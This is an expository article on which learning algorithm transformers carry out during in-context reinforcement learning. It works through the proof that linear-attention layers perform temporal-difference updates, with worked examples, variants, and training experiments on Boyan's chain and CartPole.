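# What Algorithm Runs Inside a Transformer During In-Context Reinforcement Learning

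## What in-context reinforcement learning is and what counts as evidence of its mechanism

In in-context reinforcement learning, a model improves at a decision task from the actions and rewards in its input, while its weights stay fixed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and an optimiser adjusts the agent's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Some transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) improve without that adjustment. Their input contains a record of earlier states, actions and rewards, known as the context, and their choices get better as the record grows.

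*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) provides a simple case. Its transformer played five-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among five options that each pay a noisy reward around their own unknown average. The transformer started each new bandit with an empty record. At every step it produced a probability for each option, and the experimenters drew an option from those probabilities and added the choice and its reward to the record. After 500 steps, the transformer had lost about as little reward to inferior choices as UCB and Thompson sampling, two classical algorithms for this problem, even though its weights were frozen and exploration had never been a training goal. The computation it uses to get from the record to the next choice therefore functions as a learning algorithm, but researchers disagree about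 what that computation is.

It is easy to check that the rewards in the record drive the improvement. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran an older version of the experiment with a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. With its weights frozen, the network did well on new two-armed bandits. When they removed only the reward from its input, it performed at chance.

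### The decision problem

The standard formal model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

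$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots \mid S_t=s\right]$$

Policy evaluation means estimating $v_\pi$ for a given policy, and control means finding a policy that earns more reward. Evaluation usually comes first, because an agent can use a policy's values to compute a better policy.

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state, so choices affect rewards but not the state. Researchers usually evaluate performance on bandits by regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. If option $a$ has mean reward $\mu_a$, the best option has mean reward $\mu^*$, and $a_t$ is the option chosen at step $t$, then regret after $T$ choices is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t})$.

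In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the in-context policy as $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,C)$, where $C$ is the context. The weights $\theta$ are fixed after training, so whatever the network learns about a new task has to come through $C$. Policy evaluation can also be done in context. The network then outputs a value estimate instead of an action, and the estimate becomes more accurate as $C$ gets longer. Some of the most precise results are about in-context policy evaluation.

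### Four ways to learn from one record

Temporal-difference (TD) learning goes through the record and nudges each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

$$V(S_t)\leftarrow V(S_t)+\alpha\left[R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the TD error, and $\alpha$ is a step size. When each state has a feature vector $\phi(s)$ and the estimate is $w^\top\phi(s)$, the update adds the TD error times $\alpha\phi(S_t)$ to the weight vector $w$.

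Monte Carlo estimation ignores other estimates and averages the returns that actually followed each of the $N(s)$ visits to a state:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{N(s)}\sum_{t:\,S_t=s}\left(R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots\right)$$

A model-based method first estimates the rewards $\hat r$ and transitions $\hat p$ from the record, and then solves for the values they imply, for instance by sweeping over the states until this equation holds (value iteration):

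$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big]$$

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior $p_0(\theta)$ over what the task might be (here $\theta$ stands for the task's unknown parameters, not the network's weights) and reweights it by how well each possibility explains the data $D$:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p_0(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)$$

A record of two episodes, with $\gamma=1$, shows how these methods differ. In the first episode, the agent goes from state A to state B for no reward and then earns 1 on leaving B. In the second, it starts at B and earns 0. Monte Carlo estimation gives A the value 1, since the only return seen from A was 1. TD learning, applied to the record repeatedly with small steps, settles near 1/2 for B and therefore for A. A model-based method also arrives at 1/2, by estimating the transition from A to B and the average reward at B. If the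 Bayesian learner treats the payoff at B as a coin of unknown bias, it gives 1/2 under a uniform prior but 1/3 under a prior worth one success and three failures. An output of 1/2 for state A therefore rules out Monte Carlo estimation but doesn't distinguish between TD learning, the model-based method and the Bayesian learner with a uniform prior. Bandit tasks are even less useful for telling the methods apart, because with no next state the TD error is just reward minus estimate, and a step size of one over the number of pulls turns TD learning into plain averaging.

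Control requires a rule for choosing actions as well as a rule for estimating. Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, draws one possible task from the posterior and takes the action that would be best in it. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward and takes the option with the largest total, $\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{2\log t/T_i}$, where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward from option $i$ so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it by step $t$, and $c$ is a constant.

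### What a transformer does with the record

A transformer turns each piece of the record, for instance one action with its reward, into a vector at its own position, and a stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. In an attention layer every position computes a query, a key and a value. The layer compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{D}\right)V$$

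$D$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the usual causal design, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Each operation adds its output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Adding a correction to an old vector looks like a TD update, and the TD account of in-context learning turns this resemblance into a proof. The number of layers limits how many steps the network can perform one after another in a single forward pass (one run from input to output). The network can do some of the work before the final position, because a layer can store an intermediate result at a context token for later positions to retrieve. Many proofs use linear attention,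 which drops the softmax and leaves products of matrices that are much easier to analyse.

### How networks acquire the ability

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms on many tasks, saved the complete learning histories, and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the source algorithm's policy improves over the course of a history, the transformer has to reproduce that improvement to predict the actions well. The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues is instead trained to predict the optimal action for the task, whatever the quality of the record in its input. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, treat both methods as imitation of an expert. In algorithm distillation the expert's action depends on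 the history so far, while the decision-pretrained transformer imitates an expert with access to the true task.

Training on reward does not require an expert. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to maximise total reward over several episodes in the same unfamiliar task, then repeated the process with another task. The network can score well only by using early experience to guide later choices. Large language models acquire whatever ability they have for in-context reinforcement learning chiefly by predicting the next token of text, without a deliberate curriculum of decision tasks.

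How a network was trained affects how much it means to find a reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unsurprising that a network trained to copy an algorithm ends up running it, so they study training on value error, where the objective doesn't specify a method. Moeini and colleagues make the same point in reply to critics who say that in-context reinforcement learning is trained in by design. The decision-pretrained transformer doesn't fit well into either category, because its training is supervised but provides only correct answers, without a procedure for reaching them.

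### Can implement, does implement, behaves as if

Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm as any policy that depends on a long history. Every network that improves in context implements a reinforcement-learning algorithm by that definition, so the dispute is about algorithms in a narrower sense, meaning particular steps performed on particular quantities. Claims about these narrower algorithms come in three grades.

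Theorists show that a transformer *can* implement an algorithm by giving a construction, which is an explicit choice of weights with a proof that the resulting network performs the algorithm exactly or to within a stated error. Lin and colleagues did this for Thompson sampling and a version of UCB in bandits whose rewards are linear in known features, and for UCB-VI, which adds an uncertainty bonus to value iteration. A construction does not show that training will find such weights, as *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses for the simpler case of regression. Wang, Blaser and colleagues object that the weights in Lin's construction are complicated and that nobody has seen pretraining produce them. General theorems on what networks can approximate are even weaker evidence of mechanism, because they guarantee matching outputs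 but don't specify the intermediate steps.

Showing that a trained transformer *does* implement the algorithm requires evidence from inside that transformer. Researchers can read the weights of a small enough network and compare them with weights constructed to implement the algorithm. Larger networks require indirect tools.

A linear probe is a readout $\hat y=u^\top h+b$ that researchers fit to predict some quantity $y$, such as the TD error, from the network's internal activations $h$. If the probe predicts well, $y$ can be read linearly from the activations, but later layers may not use it. The probe can also succeed only because $y$ correlates with something simpler that the activations encode, such as the latest reward.

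An ablation removes or blocks a component or activation and measures the change in behaviour. If performance collapses, the network depended on that part, but the collapse does not show what the part was computing. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses a more specific intervention, activation patching. It takes pairs of inputs that differ in one meaningful respect, copies a single attention head's activation from one run into the other, and records the change in the probability of the target answer. For a bandit, the two inputs might be histories that differ in one reward, and each hypothesis predicts where in the network that difference should have an effect.

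Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that a single neuron in a large network rarely represents a single thing. Researchers train a second network to express an activation vector $h$ as a long list of features $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_eh+b_e)$ and to reconstruct it as $\hat h=W_df+b_d$. Standard training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1$, where the penalty $\lambda\|f\|_1$ keeps most features at zero for any given input. A feature that rises and falls with the TD error is a candidate for the network's representation of that error. Calling it a TD-error feature is the researcher's interpretation, which needs support from an intervention, just as a probe result does.

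The claim that a transformer *behaves as if* it ran an algorithm rests on inputs and outputs. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a typical example, measures how far a transformer's predictions diverge from those of four candidate predictors and finds that it nearly always approximates one of them. Such a fit is informative only to the extent that the candidates differ, and different algorithms often earn similar scores. In the five-armed bandits of Duan and colleagues, with ten pulls each, the trained network and UCB both averaged a total reward of 6.7, and a greedy rule with no exploration averaged 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the greedy rule fell well behind UCB (402.8 against 457.6), but the network's 438.9 was close to the 437.6 of an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling, which is not enough to conclude that the network implements it.

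Comparing individual choice probabilities is a stricter test than comparing overall performance. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports models whose performance closely tracks Thompson sampling while their action probabilities violate conditions that any posterior sampler must meet. Another good test is to change the distribution of inputs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work in which transformers trained on least-squares regression in context failed when the prompts came from a different distribution. An actual least-squares procedure would not fail this way, so the result is evidence against the exact algorithm, but it is consistent with a learned approximation that is accurate only over the training range.

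Even if an algorithm reproduces a transformer's behaviour perfectly, the transformer may compute that behaviour in a different way. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) calls this underdetermination, meaning that training constrains how a network maps inputs to outputs but generally not how it implements the mapping. Different transformers may also use different algorithms. For regression, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that trained networks matched gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares depending on their depth and the noise in the data.

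### The competing answers

Wang, Blaser and colleagues hold that transformers trained for policy evaluation perform one TD update per layer. The emulation view is that the network reproduces a known bandit or planning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues provide the empirical basis for this view, and Lin and colleagues provide the theory. Lee and colleagues argue that their transformer is in effect a posterior sampler, but Chen and colleagues dispute this for models trained in practice. Moeini and colleagues raise a more deflationary hypothesis for the early recurrent agents, that the network identifies the training task most like the present one and acts as it would have acted there.

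In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on gridworlds and branching mazes. They report that the network stores intermediate computations in its context tokens and retrieves them when it chooses an action, and that its strategy is neither standard model-based planning nor a standard model-free method (one that, like TD learning, learns values without estimating transitions).

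## Attention layers as temporal-difference updates

The temporal-difference (TD) account has the most exact mathematics of the competing accounts. Wang, Blaser and colleagues constructed weights for a linear-attention transformer and proved that each layer applies exactly one TD update to the value estimate. The proof covers the intermediate steps as well as the output, because it gives the number held at every position after every layer. The result applies to policy evaluation, where the input contains a record of experience from a fixed policy and the state to be valued.

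### The prompt and the weights

The input is a matrix with one column for each transition and a last column for the question. Suppose each state has a feature vector of $d$ numbers, and let $\phi_i$ stand for the features of the $i$-th state in the record. A record of $n$ transitions then becomes

$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_0&\phi_1&\cdots&\phi_{n-1}&\phi_q\\ \gamma\phi_1&\gamma\phi_2&\cdots&\gamma\phi_n&0\\ R_1&R_2&\cdots&R_n&0\end{bmatrix}$$

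Each context column contains the features of the state the agent left, the discounted features of the state it reached, and the reward. The query column contains the features $\phi_q$ of the state to evaluate, with zeros underneath. In the theorem, that state is the last one in the trajectory, but the result holds for any state.

Each layer adds the output of linear attention to the matrix:

$$Z_{l+1}=Z_l+\frac1n\,P_lZ_lM\left(Z_l^\top Q_lZ_l\right)$$

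Here $Q_l$ combines the usual query and key matrices, and $P_l$ plays the part of the value matrix. The mask $M$ is an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, which stops the query column from influencing any other column. Wang and colleagues choose

$$P_l=\begin{bmatrix}0_{2d\times 2d}&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q_l=\begin{bmatrix}-C_l^\top&C_l^\top&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

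where $C_l$ can be any $d\times d$ matrix. The network's output is the bottom-right entry of the final matrix with its sign reversed.

Theorem 1 states that after $l$ layers this output equals $w_l^\top\phi_q$, where $w_0=0$ and

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac1n\,C_l\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1}+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_{j+1}-w_l^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

The term in brackets is the TD error. The rule differs from ordinary TD learning only in that it is applied in batch, averaging over all the transitions before it changes the weights. When $C_l=\alpha_lI$, this is batch TD with step size $\alpha_l$. Any other $C_l$ makes it preconditioned TD, which takes larger steps along some feature directions than others.

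$P_l$ and $Q_l$ are the transformer's own weights, which stay the same for every task. The vector $w_l$ contains the weights of the value estimate and changes from layer to layer. The network never stores $w_l$ itself, only its inner products with the features, which appear in the bottom row.

### Why a layer amounts to an update

$P_l$ has a single nonzero entry, so a layer can change only the bottom row of the matrix. The features above it stay as they were. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the upper and middle blocks of column $j$, and let $y_l^{(j)}$ be its bottom entry after $l$ layers. Multiplying out $Z_l^\top Q_lZ_l$ gives the attention score from source column $i$ to target column $j$ as $(C_la_i)^\top(b_j-a_j)$. The bottom row therefore changes by

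$$y_{l+1}^{(j)}=y_l^{(j)}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_l^{(i)}\,(C_la_i)^\top(b_j-a_j)$$

The factor $b_j-a_j$ does not depend on $i$, so it comes out of the sum. What remains is the same vector for every target column, and $w_l$ is the running total of these vectors:

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac1n\,C_l\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_l^{(i)}a_i$$

Adding up the changes over the layers gives $y_l^{(j)}=y_0^{(j)}+w_l^\top(b_j-a_j)$. In a context column the starting entry is $R_j$, and the blocks are $a_j=\phi_{j-1}$ and $b_j=\gamma\phi_j$, so

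$$y_l^{(j)}=R_j+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_j-w_l^\top\phi_{j-1}$$

This is the current TD error of that transition. In the query column, the reward and next-state features are both zero, which leaves $-w_l^\top\phi_q$, the negative of the value estimate. This is why the sign is reversed at the output. Substituting the TD errors for $y_l^{(i)}$ in the recursion for $w_l$ yields the theorem. The induction in Wang and colleagues' appendix gives the same expression for the bottom row.

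The rewards in the input are the TD errors of an estimate that assigns zero to every state. Each layer uses the current errors to improve the estimate and, in the same operation, updates the errors to match. To check the algebra, Wang and colleagues ran the network and the TD recursion side by side on random prompts with random $C_l$. After 40 layers, the two differed by only about $10^{-10}$, which is rounding error.

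Implementing TD requires multiplying one part of the input by another, which attention can do. A TD update multiplies an error by a feature vector, and the value estimate then multiplies the result by the query's features. A recurrent network without nonlinearities can only output a weighted sum of its inputs, $\sum_t u_t^\top x_t$, with weights fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a network cannot implement TD, but they only conjecture that the same is true of recurrent networks with the usual nonlinearities.

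### A chain of two transitions

Take a chain in which state $s_1$ leads to $s_2$ and $s_2$ leads to a terminal state. The first transition pays 0 and the second pays 1, and the discount is 0.9. The features are one-hot, meaning that each state has its own coordinate: $\phi(s_1)=(1,0)$ and $\phi(s_2)=(0,1)$. The terminal state has features $(0,0)$, which fixes its value at zero. The true values are 0.9 for $s_1$ and 1 for $s_2$. For a question about $s_1$, the input is

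$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0.9&0&0\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

With $n=2$ and $C_l=2I$, the factor $1/n$ cancels, so each layer adds the full TD error to the estimate. The bottom row and the implied weights change as follows.

| | Entry for $s_1\to s_2$ | Entry for $s_2\to$ end | Query entry for $s_1$ | $w_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
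| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | (0.9, 1) |

In layer 1, only the second transition has a nonzero error. Its attention score to its own column is −1, which cancels the error, and its score to the first column is 0.9, which creates an error there. The query entry doesn't change, because $s_1$ and $s_2$ share no features. In layer 2, the first column's error of 0.9 is multiplied by a score of −1 and added to the query entry. Reversing the sign gives an output of 0.9, the correct value, and further layers would change nothing.

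Information about the reward has moved back by one transition per layer. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula behind this pattern. Let $\hat P$ contain the transition frequencies observed in the record and $\hat r$ the average reward observed in each state. If the features are one-hot and $C$ scales each state's update by the inverse of its share of the record, then the estimate after $l$ updates is

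$$\hat v_l=\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}(\gamma\hat P)^j\hat r$$

An $l$-layer network of this kind uses only the next $l$ rewards. The discounted sum of later rewards can be up to $\gamma^l$ times the largest possible discounted sum. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and 15 layers, that is about 21 per cent.

The example's simple arithmetic depends on its settings. Each state accounts for half of the record, so $2I$ is the right scaling, but $C$ is part of the transformer's fixed weights and cannot suit every record. With $C=I$, the weights after two layers would be (0.225, 0.75). The reward would still take two layers to reach $s_1$, but most of its effect there would come in later layers. If the two states had overlapping features, some of the reward would affect the estimate for $s_1$ in the first layer, through their similarity and not through the transition between them.

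A single layer does nothing specific to TD learning. Since $w_0=0$, the weights after one layer are $\frac1nC_0\sum_jR_{j+1}\phi_j$, which do not depend on the next states. The right-hand $C_l^\top$ block in $Q_l$ only revises the errors in the context columns, and a one-layer network never uses the revised errors. Wang and colleagues prove that setting that block to zero does not change a one-layer network's output. Bootstrapping, the use of one state's estimate to correct another's, begins with the second layer.

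The formula from Zhao and colleagues also shows how close this TD computation is to a model-based one, because estimating the transitions and rewards and then sweeping over the estimated model $l$ times gives the same formula. In their own construction, fixed attention heads estimate $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ from the raw transitions and compress the result into a few tokens, and then one linear-attention layer performs each TD update. Its value estimates match batch TD at every depth. The network of Wang and colleagues instead keeps every transition and never forms a transition table. For a record of 2,000 transitions among 24 states, with 30 updates, Zhao and colleagues put the stored context at 383 KiB for the design that keeps every transition and 2.49 KiB for their own. Two transformers can therefore produce the same value estimate after each update while storing quite different information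 in their context tokens.

### Other algorithms from small changes

Wang and colleagues obtain three more algorithms by changing the scores, the mask or the number of heads, and verify each one numerically in the same way as Theorem 1.

Residual gradient requires a change to $Q_l$ alone:

$$Q_l^{\mathrm{RG}}=\begin{bmatrix}-C_l^\top&C_l^\top&0\\C_l^\top&-C_l^\top&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The score from column $i$ to column $j$ becomes $(C_l(a_i-b_i))^\top(b_j-a_j)$, so each TD error now multiplies $\phi_{i-1}-\gamma\phi_i$ instead of $\phi_{i-1}$. A positive error therefore raises the estimate of the earlier state and lowers that of the later one. On the chain, the weights are again (0, 1) after one layer, but they are (0.9, 0.19) after two. The update that raises the estimate for $s_1$ also lowers the estimate for $s_2$, although the only reward seen after $s_2$ was 1. With $C_l=2I$, the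 estimates then oscillate more and more widely, whereas with $C_l=I$ they converge to the correct values.

TD($\lambda$) keeps the original $P_l$ and $Q_l$ and replaces the mask. It relies on an eligibility trace, a decaying sum of the features of recently visited states, and each TD error updates every state in the trace. The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0, which is the TD rule used so far, to 1, which is equivalent to Monte Carlo estimation. The new mask has ones on the diagonal and powers of $\lambda$ below it:

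$$M^{\mathrm{TD}(\lambda)}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&\cdots&0&0\\\lambda&1&\cdots&0&0\\\vdots&\vdots&\ddots&\vdots&\vdots\\\lambda^{n-1}&\lambda^{n-2}&\cdots&1&0\\0&0&\cdots&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying by this mask replaces each transition's features with the trace up to that transition. The trace in the corollary decays by $\lambda$ at each step, while standard TD($\lambda$), as Wang and colleagues define it earlier in the paper, uses $\gamma\lambda$. Putting powers of $\gamma\lambda$ in the mask gives the standard algorithm.

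On the chain, with $\lambda=1$ and the standard decay, the trace at the second transition is $(0.9, 1)$. The single reward of 1 then sets the weights to $(0.9, 1)$ in one layer. (With the mask as printed, one layer gives $(1, 1)$, and a second layer corrects it.) A mask that connects distant positions can therefore carry a reward back along the entire trajectory in one layer, so the limit of one transition per layer comes from TD with $\lambda=0$, not from linear attention itself.

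Average-reward TD takes more machinery. It dispenses with the discount and values a state by the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the long-run average reward. The algorithm therefore has to keep track of an average $\bar r_j=\frac1j\sum_{k\le j}R_k$ as well as the weights. Its error for the $j$-th transition is

$$\delta_j=(R_j-\bar r_j)+w_l^\top(\phi_j-\phi_{j-1})$$

and each layer adds $\frac1n\,C_l\sum_j\delta_j\,\phi_{j-1}$ to $w_l$.

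Wang and colleagues add a row of zeros to the prompt as working memory and use two attention heads. One head works on the reward row, and its mask subtracts the running average from each reward. The other works on the memory row with the original mask. An output matrix adds the two results and writes them only to the memory row, so the rewards reach the next layer unchanged. After $l$ layers, the memory entry of context column $j$ is $w_l^\top\phi_j-w_l^\top\phi_{j-1}$, and the query column's entry is the negative of the value estimate. The memory row keeps these value differences separate from the rewards because the averaging mask should apply only to the rewards. In the original layout, they share a row, so the mask would average both.

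These extensions strengthen the case that attention can implement a range of TD-like computations, but they weaken the case for inferring the algorithm from the architecture. The same layer can implement several learning rules that differ in a few entries of $Q_l$ or in the mask, so training has to determine which one is used. Wang and colleagues report that training on value error led to TD rather than residual gradient, in experiments that need separate examination.

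### Why this is not gradient descent

The construction has a close predecessor in work on regression. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, proposed that a transformer given example inputs and outputs fits a linear model to them by gradient descent, carried out in the forward pass. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* developed the idea for the preconditioned form. Wang and colleagues took over the mask and the output convention from this line of work, and the family resemblance is easy to exhibit. Setting $\gamma=0$ in the prompt blanks out the middle block, and the update becomes

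$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac1n\,C_l\sum_j\left(R_{j+1}-w_l^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

This is preconditioned gradient descent on the squared error of predicting each reward from its state's features. The bottom row then holds ordinary regression residuals.

When $\gamma>0$, the prediction target $R_{j+1}+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_{j+1}$ depends on the weights. TD learning ignores this dependence when it computes the update direction, so textbooks call it a semi-gradient method. The residual gradient method includes the dependence and performs gradient descent on the squared TD error over the record.

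One might still suspect that TD descends some other, less obvious function. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) gives the standard argument that in general it does not, and the chain provides an instance. With $C=2I$, its update is

$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.9\\0&1\end{bmatrix}w_l$$

If this step were the negative gradient of a function $f(w)$, the matrix would contain the second derivatives of $f$, and its two off-diagonal entries would be equal because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. They are −0.9 and 0, so the step is not a gradient. The entries differ because the chain never goes back from $s_2$ to $s_1$, so changing the estimate for $s_2$ affects the next update to $s_1$, but not the reverse. The exception is a reversible chain, in which moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions.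 In that case, the average TD update is an exact gradient.

Evidence for gradient descent inside transformers trained on regression therefore does not carry over to reinforcement learning. A transformer that only regressed immediate rewards on features would match the TD construction at $\gamma=0$ or after a single layer, but would otherwise fail to assign any value to $s_1$ in the chain. The regression results also rest on studying the minima of a loss, while Wang and colleagues needed a different way to analyze training because they train the transformer itself by TD.

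### What the construction assumes

The theorem is exact for linear attention, whose scores can have any sign and size. In layer 1 of the chain, the second transition sends 0.9 to one column and −1 to another. A single softmax head cannot do this, because its attention weights are all positive and each source column contributes one value vector to every target. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) therefore uses a modified algorithm, which it calls weighted softmax TD, and constructs a softmax transformer with two heads per layer that implements it.

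The mask is also unusual because it lets every context column attend to every other, including later ones. In the chain, the column for the first transition has to receive its error from the second, and an ordinary language model's causal mask would block that step. Reversing the order of the record would fix this example, but not tasks in which the agent returns to earlier states and information has to travel in both directions.

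The prompt has also been processed considerably before the first layer runs. Each column pairs a state with its successor, the discount is already multiplied in, and the features are supplied from outside the network. In a typical record, states, actions and rewards sit at separate positions, so a network would first have to combine them and form a useful representation of the states. The value estimate is linear in the features, so poor features limit its accuracy no matter how many layers the network has. When Wang and colleagues demonstrated a 15-layer network of this form on 300 random tasks, its error fell as the record grew longer, but they had generated the rewards so that the features could represent the true values exactly.

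Finally, the prompt contains no actions. The network estimates how good a state is under the policy that produced the record, but the construction does not choose actions or improve the policy. Two later papers, *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) and *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026), address that part of the problem.

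## Whether training finds the temporal-difference solution

Wang and colleagues tested whether training reaches the constructed weights. They trained a linear-attention transformer to predict values, starting from small random weights, and compared the resulting matrices with the constructed ones entry by entry.

### Training on random chains

Each training task was a random variant of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. The chain has ten states in a row, and from most of them the process moves ahead by one state with probability $\epsilon$ or by two with probability $1-\epsilon$. From the last state, it returns to a state drawn from a random distribution. For every task, Wang and colleagues drew new transition probabilities and gave each state a new reward and a new vector of four features. With ten values to fit and only four features, a linear estimate usually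 cannot be exact.

The prompt had the same format as in the construction, with 30 transitions and a state to evaluate. Write $f_\theta(Z)$ for the transformer's output on prompt $Z$, and $Z'$ for the prompt one step later. The training rule was TD learning in its ordinary role, as a way of adjusting a network's weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\left[R+\gamma f_\theta(Z')-f_\theta(Z)\right]\nabla_\theta f_\theta(Z)$$

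TD learning can therefore occur at two levels in this experiment. The training rule changes $P$ and $Q$ over many tasks. The construction's TD updates would change the value estimate from layer to layer while $P$ and $Q$ stay fixed, but the training rule does not require these updates.

The main experiment used three layers that shared one $P$ and one $Q$. With four features, each matrix is 9 by 9, which makes 162 trainable numbers, and Wang and colleagues did not force any of them to zero. Each of the 4,000 tasks supplied 320 updates. Averaged over 30 random seeds and rescaled, the trained matrices came out close to

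$$P\approx\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q\approx\begin{bmatrix}-I&I&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

This is the TD construction with $C=I$. The rescaling divides each matrix by its largest absolute entry and, if necessary, reverses the signs of both matrices. Reversing both signs does not change the computation, and the division removes only the step size, which the construction does not fix.

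Rescaling does not affect the ratio between the two blocks of $Q$, which determines the discount the network uses. Equal blocks give the discount $\gamma$ supplied in the prompt. If the right-hand block were $cI$ instead of $I$, the error in each context column would be $R+c\gamma w^\top\phi'-w^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the state and its successor. The network would then be doing TD learning with discount $c\gamma$. The residual gradient method would need two more nonzero blocks in the second row of $Q$, but those entries stayed near zero.

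Networks with two and four layers ended in the same pattern, and the match improved with depth. One-layer networks reached a different solution, in which the right-hand block of $Q$ is also zero. This difference is weak evidence about what training favours, because that block has no effect on the output of a one-layer network. Only weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, changes it.

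### Unshared weights, softmax attention and CartPole

When each layer had its own weights, the trained network matched the construction less closely. In a three-layer network, the first layer came close to the construction, but the right-hand block of $Q$ faded in the deeper layers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles. The fading in the last layer has a simpler explanation, because that layer's right-hand block cannot affect the output, just as in a one-layer network. The fading in the middle layer does affect the output, so the computation in that layer departs from the plain construction.

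Wang and colleagues also compared these networks' outputs with those of batch TD, whose step size was tuned by the same training procedure. They measured the difference between the two sets of value estimates, the cosine similarity between the TD weight vector and the best linear fit to the network's estimates, and the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two outputs with respect to the query's features. Within a few hundred tasks, both similarities were near 1 and the value difference had dropped considerably. These results support the claim that the networks behave as if they ran TD, which is a weaker claim than the results for the shared-weight networks support.

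For softmax attention, all the evidence is of this weaker kind. A three-layer softmax network produced values close to those of batch TD. The fitted weights grew more similar, but the gradients grew less similar. Wang and colleagues expected this, since a TD estimate is linear in the query's features and a softmax network's output need not be. When they switched to tasks whose true values were exactly linear in the features, the gradient similarity rose. But on such tasks any accurate value estimator will look more like linear TD, whatever it computes internally.

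Wang and colleagues also trained on CartPole, the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has more complicated dynamics. They varied the masses, pole length, gravity, force and time step from task to task, and used a random policy that pushed the cart right with a fixed probability. After 10,000 tasks with 250 transitions in each prompt, the shared weights again approached the construction, with some noise, so the result does not depend on the simple structure of Boyan's chain. The experiment is less realistic than the name CartPole suggests, because the features and rewards were still random functions of the state and the prompt had the same format.

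### When the tasks vary too little

Wang and colleagues did not observe the TD solution when every task had the same starting distribution and transition probabilities, or when every task had the same features. They conclude that the task distribution has to be difficult enough for the solution to appear. A likely reason is that training can build anything common to all tasks into the weights, which leaves less for the network to work out from the record.

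Transformers trained for in-context prediction show a related dependence on their training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on fixed pools of tasks. With small pools, the predictions matched a Bayesian predictor that considers only the tasks in the pool, and with large pools they matched one whose prior covers the whole distribution the tasks came from. At intermediate sizes, the networks generalised first and later shifted to memorising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* reports two similar thresholds for transformers trained on Markov chains. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training with 10 tasks but falls with 100.

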